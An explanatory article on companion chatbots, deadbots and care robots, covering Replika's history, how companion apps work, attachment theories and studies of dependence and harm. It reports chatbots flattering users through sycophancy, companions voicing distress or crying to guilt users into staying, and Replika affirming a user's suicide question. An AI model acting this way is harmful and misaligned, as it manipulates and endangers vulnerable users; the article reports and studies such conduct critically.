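# Companion chatbots, deadbots and care robots: emotional bonds, dependence and harm

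## What companion chatbots, deadbots and care robots are

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that people use mainly as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, is among the best known. Chai and Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, built large catalogues of characters that users write for one another. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, a companion differs from other software because it keeps the same character and continues the relationship from one conversation to the next, whereas an assistant's session ends once it has answered a question.

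General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are made for any task, from homework to recipes, but some people also use them as companions, for example to talk about a break-up. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes the two kinds of product by how they are marketed. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* defines companions as products that companies sell as friendship, romance, emotional support or a cure for loneliness. But the regulator also counts children's use of either product for "companion-type purposes", a broad category that covers both chatting about feelings and asking for advice about physical health. Any figure for how many people use chatbots for company depends on how broadly the study defines that use.

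A deadbot imitates a particular dead person in text, in voice or as a moving avatar. Some researchers call it a griefbot or generative ghost. Its makers use material the person left behind, such as messages, emails and recordings. Unlike an ordinary companion app, a deadbot therefore also involves the person it imitates, who may never have agreed to it.

A care robot is a physical machine meant to give company, reminders or comfort, mostly to older people. Examples include PARO, a robotic seal that responds to stroking but does not talk; ElliQ, a talking tabletop device; and Hyodol, a talking doll. A relative, care home or public agency often chooses the robot for the person who will use it, whereas most users of companion apps download them themselves.

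### How Replika began

The companion app and the deadbot share an origin. Eugenia Kuyda was a journalist in Moscow when she befriended Roman Mazurenko. Both later moved to San Francisco to work on startups. Kuyda's startup, Luka, made a chatbot that recommended restaurants. In late 2015, a hit-and-run driver killed Mazurenko, then 34, while he was visiting Moscow. Kuyda recalled in Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend* that he had left very little: some clothes, a few social media accounts he hardly used, and their text messages, which she kept rereading.

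She collected the messages, removed the most personal ones and fed the rest into a neural network, a program that picks up statistical patterns from examples. According to The Week, her first words to it, three months after the death, were "This is your digital monument." Newton (2016) reported in *Speak, Memory* that people who missed Mazurenko wrote to the bot and felt closer to him as a result. His mother used it to find out what he had thought about various subjects, and described an illusion that he was there.

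Luka then put the bot into its existing app, where anyone could talk to it. Strangers wrote in to ask for bots of themselves or of people they had lost, according to Quartz (2017). Kuyda also noticed how openly people confided in an imitation of a man they had never met, and the company stopped working on restaurants.

The first Replika, which Quartz dates to March 2017 (other accounts put the public launch in November), was still closer to a deadbot than to a companion. It asked users questions to learn to write like them, but answering the questions turned out to matter too. Quartz's reporter started using the app during a bad week, when he was rating his days at around 4 out of 10, and his ratings rose as he went over each day with it. That is one man's experience, but the product developed in that direction. A companion starts nearly blank and collects material about its user, whereas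 a deadbot imitates one person from a finished body of text about them.

### The parts of a companion app

The core of a companion chatbot is a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text until it can plausibly continue whatever text it receives. The model by itself has no settled character and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the rest of the app supplies the character and the memory. Replika's maker, Luka, says it combines its own models with other companies' models and some scripted dialogue.

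The character comes from a persona description, written instructions that the app gives the model along with each message. Developers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. These descriptions can be plain. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, built a companion called Lita and ran it for a month with nine colleagues. They described Lita as a child near the end of primary school who writes casually, in a sentence or two, and never poetically.

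Companion chatbots store memories outside the model. Lita kept the last 20 turns of conversation, up to 100 facts about each user, some observations about the user's habits, and up to 50 first-person notes about itself. Replika has memory entries that the user can see, add and delete, and a hidden layer that draws on patterns in the whole conversation history.

The current Replika app offers voice and video calls and an avatar that the user can restyle. It also messages users first. This requires a separate mechanism, because a language model runs only when something calls it. In Lita, a timer started this process every three minutes for each user. The system picked a prompt for a message (the recent conversation, a memory, or a "thought" of Lita's own) and had the model write a draft. A second model call then decided whether to send it, with instructions to hold it back when in doubt. *A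 Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) treats this initiative as the main difference between companionship and software that only responds, and also as the part most likely to overstep. It proposes letting users set how often the system may write, about what, and at which hours.

*Replika AI Companion*, a third-party listing from December 2026, describes a free allowance of around 100 messages and two plans with unlimited chat, at $79.99 and $89.99 a year. Replika's help pages have also listed "Romantic Partner" status as a paid feature, so paying may change the kind of relationship a user has with the chatbot as well as how much they can chat. Kuyda defends subscriptions by arguing that a user who pays is not the product. That is a fair point when the alternative is advertising, but a subscription still gives the company a reason to want users who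 would be sorry to leave.

### From a message to a reply

Companies publish little about how their chatbots process a message such as "My sister is coming on Saturday and I'm dreading it." In *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, Gupta and Hsu (2026) describe every step for a system they designed for a children's toy, and the main steps are common to the field.

1. The system turns the message into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
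2. It compares this list with the embeddings of everything in its memory and fetches the closest matches. One might be a note that the sisters quarrelled at Christmas. If a match is too weak, the system ignores it, so that stray facts stay out of the reply.
3. It assembles one long text from its standing instructions, the memories it has fetched, a short profile of the user, the last few messages and the new one.
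4. The language model continues that text, and the continuation is the reply. It may well mention Christmas.
5. The system saves the message and the reply for later searches.

Once the user has gone quiet, the system reviews the whole conversation, extracts facts worth keeping and merges them with those it has already stored. It also deletes memories whose retention score falls below a set threshold. The score is R = e^(−t/S), where t is the number of days since the system last used the memory and S is a strength that starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every use. When t is 3, a memory the system has never used scores about 0.05, and one it has used four times scores about 0.55. Under this rule, the sister stays in memory as long as the user keeps bringing her up, though Gupta and Hsu did not test it.

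The search in step 2 creates the feeling that a friend has remembered something. Kuyda thinks search alone does this badly because it finds memories that resemble the message, whereas a friend brings things up unprompted and chooses them well. Asking about someone's baby creates a connection, but asking about a headache from six months ago is strange.

Users may not notice when part of the system fails. Two of Lita's three long-lived memory stores never consolidated anything, because the code compared entries by splitting them at spaces, which the Japanese entries didn't have. The nine users still rated its recall above the midpoint of the scale, presumably because they judged it on plain facts, which it stored properly. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only months after the trial.

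### Why ratings can favour warm and agreeable replies

A model's manner comes partly from the persona text and usually also from further training on people's judgements of its replies. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same short exchange, or a user taps a thumbs-up, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely.

In the example of the sister, one reply calls the visit exhausting and tells the user that dreading it is completely understandable. Another asks whether the user has ever told the sister what went wrong at Christmas. Many raters would pick the first, and they might be right about that moment. But they rate the replies before Saturday, so the data don't include whether the sisters made up or the user stopped phoning because the chatbot was easier company. Over many thousands of such comparisons, a model can drift towards warmth and agreement without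 anyone having asked for it. Researchers call the tendency to agree sycophancy, and Ikeda and Ishikawa cite earlier work in which assistants trained this way told users what they wanted to hear.

Developers can resist this drift. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that Replika's human trainers work from a written description of what makes a good conversation and a good relationship, and she would like to score companions on whether their users flourish. But flourishing takes months or years to measure, far longer than the second it takes a user to give a thumbs-up.

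### Reading the studies

A survey might find that people who talk to a companion chatbot every day are lonelier than people who don't. This is a correlation, which means that two things vary together. The chatbot may have made its users lonelier, lonely people may have sought out a chatbot, or a divorce may have led to both. A single survey of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, however many people answer it.

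A randomized trial can test, within limits, whether using a chatbot causes a change in people. Researchers assign participants by chance either to use the chatbot or to do something else, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference between them, beyond what luck would produce, comes from the assignment. However, researchers can only assign people to use an app for a month, not to fall in love with it. Trials also tend to report other findings, for instance that the participants who chatted most ended up worse off. If participants chose how much to chat, that finding is only a correlation, even though it comes from a trial.

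A confidence interval shows how uncertain a result is because of chance. Lita's users rated "remembered what we talked about before" at 66.7% of the scale's range, with a 95% interval from 50.0 to 81.5, so the data fit anything from the midpoint to strong agreement. They rated "felt that Lita understood me" at 24.1%, with an interval from 11.1 to 38.9. The intervals are wide because there were only nine users, but they don't overlap, so these users probably did feel remembered more than they felt understood. When a study compares two groups, an interval for the difference that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect. Intervals account only for chance, so they don't reflect any bias from all nine users having worked with the people who built Lita.

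Many studies measure loneliness with the UCLA scale, a questionnaire with 20 questions about things like feeling left out or lacking company. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80, and a higher total means a lonelier person. Someone whose answers to two questions each become one step less lonely drops two points. Points on the three-question version of the scale are not comparable with points on the long one.

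Kuyda described both versions in a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eugenia Kuyda*, and acknowledged that such self-reports are not very precise. Replika also asked users right after a conversation whether it had left them feeling better, worse or the same, and she said 80% of the answers were "better". That figure had no comparison group, and a person can feel better after every chat without their UCLA score changing over a year.

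Questionnaires on emotional dependence measure how far people agree that they turn to the system first for comfort, that losing access would upset them (called separation distress in the research literature), and that they have tried and failed to cut down. Failed attempts to cut down are more worrying than separation distress, because they point to use that the person no longer wants, while someone who would miss a chatbot may simply like it. A total score combines the two, so a rise in "dependence" can mean different things depending on which answers changed.

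## Why people bond with machines

People who wrote to the Mazurenko bot knew he was dead and that a program was answering, but some still felt closer to him. Theories of why this happens differ on how much a user has to believe about the machine. They also predict different outcomes over months of use, which matters more for assessing harm.

### The ELIZA effect

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank and rearranged the sentence around it. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA might ask who in particular the user was thinking of. If it found no keyword, it replied with a stock line such as "Please go on". The therapist's role helped a great deal, because patients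 assume that a psychiatrist who says "Tell me about boats" has a reason, and ELIZA's users likewise imagined reasons for its replies.

Weizenbaum wrote in a 1966 paper, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that some users were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Berry and Ciston (2024) looked for her in MIT's records and are satisfied that she did use ELIZA. They are less sure about the famous printed conversation with a "young lady", which exists in several edited versions and may draw on more than one user.

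The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the ELIZA effect as a tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant. If this error were the only reason people bond with machines, we would not expect people who don't think a machine has feelings to become close to it.

The evidence mostly suggests that people can bond with a machine without believing it has feelings. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who chat with AI socially into five groups by how they described the relationship. The closest group averaged 6.69 out of 7 on feeling in step with the AI, but only 3.94 on whether it could feel things such as joy or fear, just under the midpoint of 4. That group had only about 30 people, and its average could hide some firm believers among the sceptics. But the next-closest group, more than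 a third of the sample, also averaged below the midpoint, at 3.36. Belief tends to rise with closeness (the most distant users averaged 1.13), so it may help people bond, or bonding may encourage it.

### Politeness to computers

The theory that "computers are social actors" explains why people respond socially to machines without assuming that people hold false beliefs about them. For most of human history, only living things, and mostly other humans, gave off rich social signals. According to the theory, people therefore evolved quick, automatic responses to signals such as praise, and machines are too recent for evolution to have changed those responses.

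When someone asks how they did, people answer more kindly than they would to a third party. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass et al. (1999) tested whether people do the same with computers. A computer taught each participant some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the teaching on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave more positive and less varied ratings. The result held in two studies of 30 people each, one with a text-based computer and one with a voice.

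If people's social response to computers is automatic and ancient, familiarity with computers should not change it. Heyselaar (2023) tested this in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* by repeating the text version of the experiment with 132 people. In the original, people rated a computer 5.6 on average when they answered on that same computer and 4.5 when they answered on another one. In the repeat, both averages were 5.7. People may now assume that all computers share their data, and so have been polite in both rooms. Heyselaar suspects instead that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. If so, the effect will fade for chatbots too.

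*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* defends the theory for chatbots by arguing that they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. If novelty is responsible, bonds should weaken as chatbots become ordinary, but they need not weaken if the cues are responsible. In that case, the failed replication is also weak evidence about companions, because it deliberately used a computer that gave almost no cues. The computer called itself "this computer" and never used anyone's name. Either way, politeness is a much weaker response than attachment, since people can be polite to strangers without missing them afterwards.

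### Companions as attachment figures

Attachment theory deals with the stronger bonds. John Bowlby developed it to explain the tie between infants and the people who look after them, and later psychologists extended it to adult relationships. Distress makes a person seek out someone who seems protective, and contact with that figure restores calm. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, gives four signs of such a bond:

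- proximity maintenance, a lasting wish to stay close to the figure;
- separation distress after its loss or a long absence;
- a safe haven, which means turning to the figure for comfort when upset;
- a secure base, which means drawing enough confidence from the relationship to go off and do other things.

The older idea of a parasocial relationship describes a one-sided bond with a television presenter or other media figure. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of how chatbots behave as companions, treats bonds with chatbots as a variant that is still one-sided, but in which the figure seems to reply. De Freitas argues that this makes the bond stronger. A companion chatbot responds, is always available and rarely criticises, whereas a celebrity can't respond to a fan's bad day and a friend may be asleep or unsympathetic.

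Attachment theory implies that losing a companion should feel different from losing any other favourite product. In a survey that De Freitas cites, Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and less only than a pet. These were forecasts by people who already liked the app, though they distinguish grief from disappointment. The evidence is thinnest for the idea that a companion acts as a secure base. Some users report feeling more connected to other people, but few studies compare that benefit with the benefits of other kinds of support.

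The theory also predicts who will bond, and when. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites work by Xie and Pentina in which people became attached when they were distressed, lacked human company and found the replies supportive. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) applies two lasting traits that psychologists measure, attachment anxiety and avoidance, to chatbot use. People high in anxiety fear rejection and crave closeness, while people high in avoidance are uncomfortable with intimacy. A partner that never withdraws should appeal most to people high in anxiety. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies, found that emotional dependence on AI was associated with anxious attachment, although almost all of those studies were single surveys.

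People tend to grow anxious and seek more reassurance when someone they are attached to responds inconsistently. An AI companion is always available, but after a year of steady behavior it can change overnight because the company updated the model.

### The spiral of self-disclosure

Attachment theory explains why someone turns to a companion on a bad evening, but not how they came to turn to that companion. To explain this, researchers often look to self-disclosure. Between people, one person reveals something slightly risky, the other responds warmly and reveals something in return, and both feel safe enough to go further. If a user admits to dreading a sister's visit, a chatbot might reply that it finds family gatherings hard too. The chatbot has no family and risks nothing by saying so, but the user may still feel encouraged to reveal more.

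Participants in a three-week study that Heyselaar cites began enthusiastically, but their ratings of intimacy and likeability fell each time they talked to the chatbot. If the spiral works with machines, intimacy should have grown with each conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks, and their sense of being understood also fell. Yet they were comfortable telling it personal things, rating their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average. They may have confided in it because it felt safe, even without growing intimacy. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) similarly notes that users needn't worry about annoying a chatbot by coming back too often.

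### Companions as objects of care

People also look after those they are close to. De Freitas proposed in 2026 that AI companions draw on this caregiving motive as well as on the need for comfort. A companion that says it will be lonely without the user seems to need protection, so leaving means abandoning someone in distress as well as giving up comfort. De Freitas describes this pull as unique to AI companions, though in his own comparison he lists pets and humans as eliciting care too. Companies can write the distress into the product and time it for when a user tries to log off, which seems to be new.

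The main evidence so far is that people chat for longer when a companion chatbot answers their goodbye with a guilt-laden reply. This doesn't show that they stay because they care about the chatbot, since a strange reply could also make them curious or annoyed. De Freitas offers two better tests. If researchers first strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for example by letting it remember them, its displays of distress should keep them chatting longer. If caring for a companion uses up care that would have gone to other people, feelings of guilt and responsibility should help explain why heavy users see less of others, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users get from it. Neither prediction has a published result yet.

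### Liking and wanting

Attachment alone doesn't show whether a bond is good or bad, because people also grieve for partners who made them happy. Kirk and colleagues use a distinction from research on motivation between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may feel a stronger urge to play every month and enjoy it less.

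Enjoyment explains why someone returns to a companion they like. If they come to enjoy it less but want it more, something else must be sustaining the use, which suggests dependence. In a long marriage, excitement also fades while attachment deepens, but Kirk and colleagues argue that people in a healthy relationship gain something in exchange for the lost novelty, such as a deeper sense of connection. The warning sign is therefore falling enjoyment and growing desire with no improvement in connection or wellbeing. The account would fail if people stopped using companions once they stopped enjoying them, but in the four-week trial a minority of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less.

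Wanting is difficult to measure. Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on separation distress, which people can also feel about a chatbot they simply like.

### Compensation or displacement

A study cited in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* found that Danish high school students who used chatbots for friend-like conversations were lonelier than students who didn't use chatbots. Two rival accounts explain such findings equally well.

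On the compensation account, people turn to a companion chatbot because they are already lonely, for example after a divorce or a move, and it fills part of the gap. Their loneliness should then ease or at least level off while use continues, their time with people shouldn't fall, and they should use the chatbot less once they have friends around again. On the displacement account, time with the chatbot replaces time with people and makes users lonelier, even those who had plenty of friends to begin with. The chatbot may satisfy the need that would have prompted a phone call, or it may make other people seem unpredictable and tiring by comparison. If the chatbot is taken away, people who were compensating should become lonelier, while people whose social life it had displaced should, in time, start seeing others again.

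In experiments that De Freitas cites, a chat with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a chat with a human stranger. It kept doing so through a week of daily use, but the benefit didn't build up. These short-term results can't show whether the chats are a useful stopgap or the start of a habit that crowds out friends.

Membership in Sahandi and Banks's five groups explained 34% of the differences in how close and cared for the AI made people feel, but only 4% of the differences in loneliness. The closest group was also the least lonely, which fits poorly with the idea that the loneliest people form the strongest bonds, unless their companions had already helped them. Kirk and colleagues found that people with poorer social lives enjoyed the chatbot less but ended up wanting more AI companionship, so some users may return more out of need than for pleasure. A person can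 also start using a companion because of loneliness and then see less of other people because of the companion. Only studies that measure the same people repeatedly can distinguish between these possibilities.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to calling heavy chatbot use an addiction. Researchers had published at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that a habit should be called an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning in daily life, and that the research on chatbots lacked such evidence. New technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, and a false diagnosis can lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

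Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, reply that missing real cases is harmful too. They analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use, and compared them with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction:

- salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts);
- mood modification (the person uses it to change how they feel);
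- tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect);
- withdrawal (stopping feels bad);
- conflict (it interferes with the rest of life);
- relapse (attempts to cut down fail).

The first two describe a new romance just as well. Conflict and relapse are harder to dismiss, and Shen and colleagues found reports of both. These reports counter the claim that nobody is suffering, but they can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction and kept those that fitted the definition. No clinician examined the people who wrote the posts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) notes that earlier work had not checked whether Griffiths's components fit teenagers' chatbot use.

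Only one of Shen and colleagues' three types centres on a bond with the chatbot; the others are escapist roleplay and an endless pursuit of information. Dagnino and colleagues found the same mixture across the wider literature, where researchers use "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" almost interchangeably. Dagnino's team distinguishes between compulsive use, letting AI do one's thinking, and emotional dependence. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who can't sleep without saying goodnight to Replika might both count as "dependent", but they would need different help.

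Chatbot addiction is not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains that the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual includes gambling and gaming disorders, while the American manual includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming only as a condition for further study. The WHO's criteria for gaming disorder are impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite harm, typically over 12 months. Clinicians could assess heavy users of companion chatbots against the same criteria over a similar period, which would test the case for a diagnosis much better than another questionnaire.

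## Interviews, forum posts and reactions to changed companions

Marita Skjuve, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, posted questions on Facebook pages and similar places for Replika users, and 11 men and 7 women with an average age of 36 agreed to long phone interviews. According to SINTEF's *Could a chatbot be your friend or romantic partner?*, most had tried the app out of curiosity about the technology, not to find a friend. One woman called it "just sort of a fun little thing to do" at first, and later an intimate relationship. The users confided in Replika sooner than they would have in another person, because it wouldn't judge them.

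One participant said that getting comfortable with Replika had made it easier to talk to other people, but also said, "I could never bring myself to delete it." Skjuve worried about the power this attachment gave Luka, the company behind Replika. The app was still free, but a paywall was due in six months, and she expected some users to feel that Luka had lured them into a relationship and then charged them for it.

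Her group later followed 25 users for 12 weeks. According to Wu's summary in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), relationships generally formed gradually as people kept talking, though users differed a lot in how much they disclosed. In the three-week study that Heyselaar cites, by contrast, intimacy fell with each conversation. People who choose a companion and keep it may respond differently from people who try one for a study.

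### "Too human and not human enough"

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) reported worse experiences with the same app in *Too human and not human enough*. They searched Reddit's Replika forum for words such as "lonely", "therapist" and "suicide", and analysed 582 posts about mental health that 500 users had written between 2017 and 2021. Bad experiences came up in 218 posts and good ones in 144. Searching for these words selects for people in trouble, so the ratio doesn't measure how often Replika harmed its users.

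Laestadius and colleagues use "emotional dependence" to mean that people kept the relationship going even though they described it as harming them, which is narrower than needing the app for comfort. Many also felt that Replika needed them, which the researchers call role-taking. One user felt guilty about neglecting Replika and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Another felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika but couldn't delete it, because it was their best friend. When a third announced a plan to delete the app, the chatbot "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. These posts are early examples of the caregiving motive that De Freitas proposed in 2026. They don't all depend on a false belief, since one person wrote both that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other.

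Replika was "not human enough" for some users in crisis. When one user asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, Replika answered "it would, yes." Another, who was about to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to, got replies that made things worse. The language models behind these replies are long out of date, so these examples are weak evidence of how a companion would answer today. But someone with only one source of support is still vulnerable if that source fails.

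After every major software update, many users wrote distraught posts. One user who hadn't heard about an update thought that "even their Replika" hated them. The worst disruption came in late 2020, when Luka moved free features into the paid plan. Some people who couldn't afford the plan wrote about losing a friend or partner, and a few mentioned self-harm, much as Skjuve had feared.

Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found Replika. This favours the compensation account, although people may not notice a chatbot gradually replacing their friends.

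### Students who said Replika had saved their lives

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, used a better recruitment method. In late 2021 they emailed randomly chosen people from a list of Replika's users and offered a $20 gift card for completing a long survey. The 1,006 respondents were adult students who had used the app for more than a month. On a standard scale, 90% were lonely, including 43% who were severely or very severely lonely.

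Thirty of the students, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that on at least one occasion it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". The paper's summary makes the weaker claim that Replika halted suicidal thoughts. The survey didn't ask whether Replika had prevented suicide attempts, so the 30 weren't trying to give the researchers the answer they wanted, and other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

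Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't establish that Replika prevented 30 attempts. Many suicidal crises pass, and a person who talked to Replika during one might credit it whether or not it helped. At the time, the app also referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, so the referrals may deserve some of the credit. Students whom Replika had made worse may have quit within the first month or ignored the email, and anyone who died couldn't answer. Maples and colleagues warn about selection bias, and they had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use the app.

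Among the other 976 students, 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither. Here too, the students had to judge what their social lives would have been like without the app, which is hard to know.

### Who posts and what they remember

Skjuve and Laestadius could both be right about Replika, because they heard from different people. Someone who volunteers for an interview about a chatbot friendship probably values it, while someone who posts about therapy or suicide is often having a bad time. Users who found the app dull and deleted it appear in neither study. The answers also depend on the questions. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* surveyed 66 Replika users from Facebook and Reddit in 2019, and one of the two questions it analysed was "What do you like about interacting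 with your Replika?"

Like the Reddit posts about addiction, such accounts show what an experience is like but not how common it is. It is also hard to tell whether the companion caused the benefits people remember, because people often seek support when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a month later anyway.

Matching can help with this. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matches Reddit users who took up a companion with others who had posted about as often and had expressed similar levels of loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking, then compares the two groups before and after. This rules out some explanations, but researchers can only match people on what they wrote, so a divorce that someone never posted about can still distort the comparison.

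### Comfort and dependence in the same post

Later studies have included chatbots other than Replika. For *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Some were deeply attached to the chatbot but denied that it was a person, much like the closest group in Sahandi and Banks's survey.

In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) sorted 5,370 recent posts and their comments from 11 Reddit forums into themes. Four of the forums were about companion chatbots, and most of the rest were about religion, spirituality or mental health. The researchers paraphrased quotations to protect the writers. The same post often described both comfort and dependence. One person, who worked odd hours and came home to an empty house, began looking forward to returning to the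 chatbot. Another, who was already in therapy, used AI characters to cope with anxiety, alcoholism and an abusive situation, depended on them, and hoped they would never change.

One user wrote that they had cried to an AI character during a depressive spell and found it comforting until it switched to generic crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. This is a difficulty for anyone who designs safety features. Another user, who had chatted so much that it affected their work, told a favourite character to hold them to their limits, which helped only because the user had set those limits.

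Posts on the religious forums describe a kind of displacement that loneliness scales wouldn't measure. One Christian worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God when prayers seemed to go unanswered. Other members often argued with posts like these, telling heavy users to meet real people or pointing out that a role-play app isn't therapy.

### Reliance and harm in donated chats

People's descriptions of their chats may differ from the chats themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users. Removing pure role-play left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people read each transcript and labelled the user's messages using a new taxonomy of relational risks, which lists 14 behaviours that may signal overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm.

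At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages, and five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". Statements about no longer needing other people occurred five times in the whole collection.

The team found harm in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. One woman told her chatbot partner that it had helped keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. A man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking for his name. He was furious, but more because of the bad reply than because he relied on the app. Reliance and harm often occurred together, partly because the list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence" and the list of harms includes "dependency". The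 chats are also of little use for studying change over time, because half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates had histories spanning a few hours at most.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. A model was given one message, with up to five messages on either side, and classified whether a behaviour was present. They scored each detector by F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R) and is 1 for a perfect detector. Precision, P, is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of real cases that it finds.

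A detector counted as satisfactory if it scored at least 0.70 on finding the behaviour and at least 0.80 on average across "present" and "absent". For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up passed. Letting the AI judge one's feelings was easy to detect, at 0.93, while treating it as a genuine companion only just passed, at 0.70. No set-up passed for not needing to talk to others, the behaviour closest to social displacement, or for returning compulsively, the closest to difficulty cutting down. There were only five examples of one and a single example of the other, so good results were unlikely.

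These scores would probably be lower in a real app. Nguyen's team picked the best of many set-ups using the same data, and one in five test messages contained the behaviour, far more than in ordinary chats. Suppose the 0.93 detector has precision and recall of 0.93. In the test, it would wrongly flag about 1.75% of the messages without the behaviour. The full collection has 12,726 user messages, 87 of which show the behaviour. At the same rates, the detector would catch 81 of them and raise about 220 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. That might be acceptable if an alarm leads to a gentle question, but not if it cuts someone off. Nguyen and colleagues likewise argue for responding to repeated patterns and requiring stronger evidence before more intrusive steps.

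### Replika without erotic role-play

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Luka removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere and without warning. The removal changed many companions at once, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Companions that used to engage in erotic role-play now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 switch back.

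De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to label their emotional tone. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting much more. The share of negative posts is therefore a better measure, and it rose by 11 percentage points. That share had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely, and it fell by 4 points after an ordinary update in June 2023.

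*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), citing the same research, reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If those percentages refer to the same collection of posts, there were about 4 such posts before the change and 63 after it. The fivefold increase in share therefore starts from a very small number, although 63 such posts in under a month is still a lot for one forum.

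These comparisons are good evidence that the update caused the distress on the forums. They don't show what share of Replika's users suffered, because contented users had little reason to post and the people who posted in February weren't all the same people who had posted in January. Nobody measured the same users' mental health before and after the update.

De Freitas and colleagues think users felt they had lost the original companion. Earlier research suggests that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memories, so a partner who remembers everything but turns cold may seem like a stranger. Some free users, who had never had erotic role-play, also said their Replika's personality had changed, which fits this explanation.

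De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who rated Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. The respondents also felt about as close to colleagues as to brands, so they may have been unusually solitary. Sex and Psychology describes another study, in which 29 users in romantic relationships with Replika, aged 16 to 72, answered open-ended questions. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* takes its title from one of them, a 66-year-old man who called his Replika his wife. Others described emotional breakdowns after the update.

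### When an app closes

Users who dislike an update can complain and perhaps get their old companion back, which is usually impossible after a closure. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, Jaime Banks studied how its users understood the loss. According to Wu's summary, some saw it as the deletion of software and others as a metaphorical or literal death. Nguyen and colleagues add that some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. These are again self-reports, with no measurement from before the closure.

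### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

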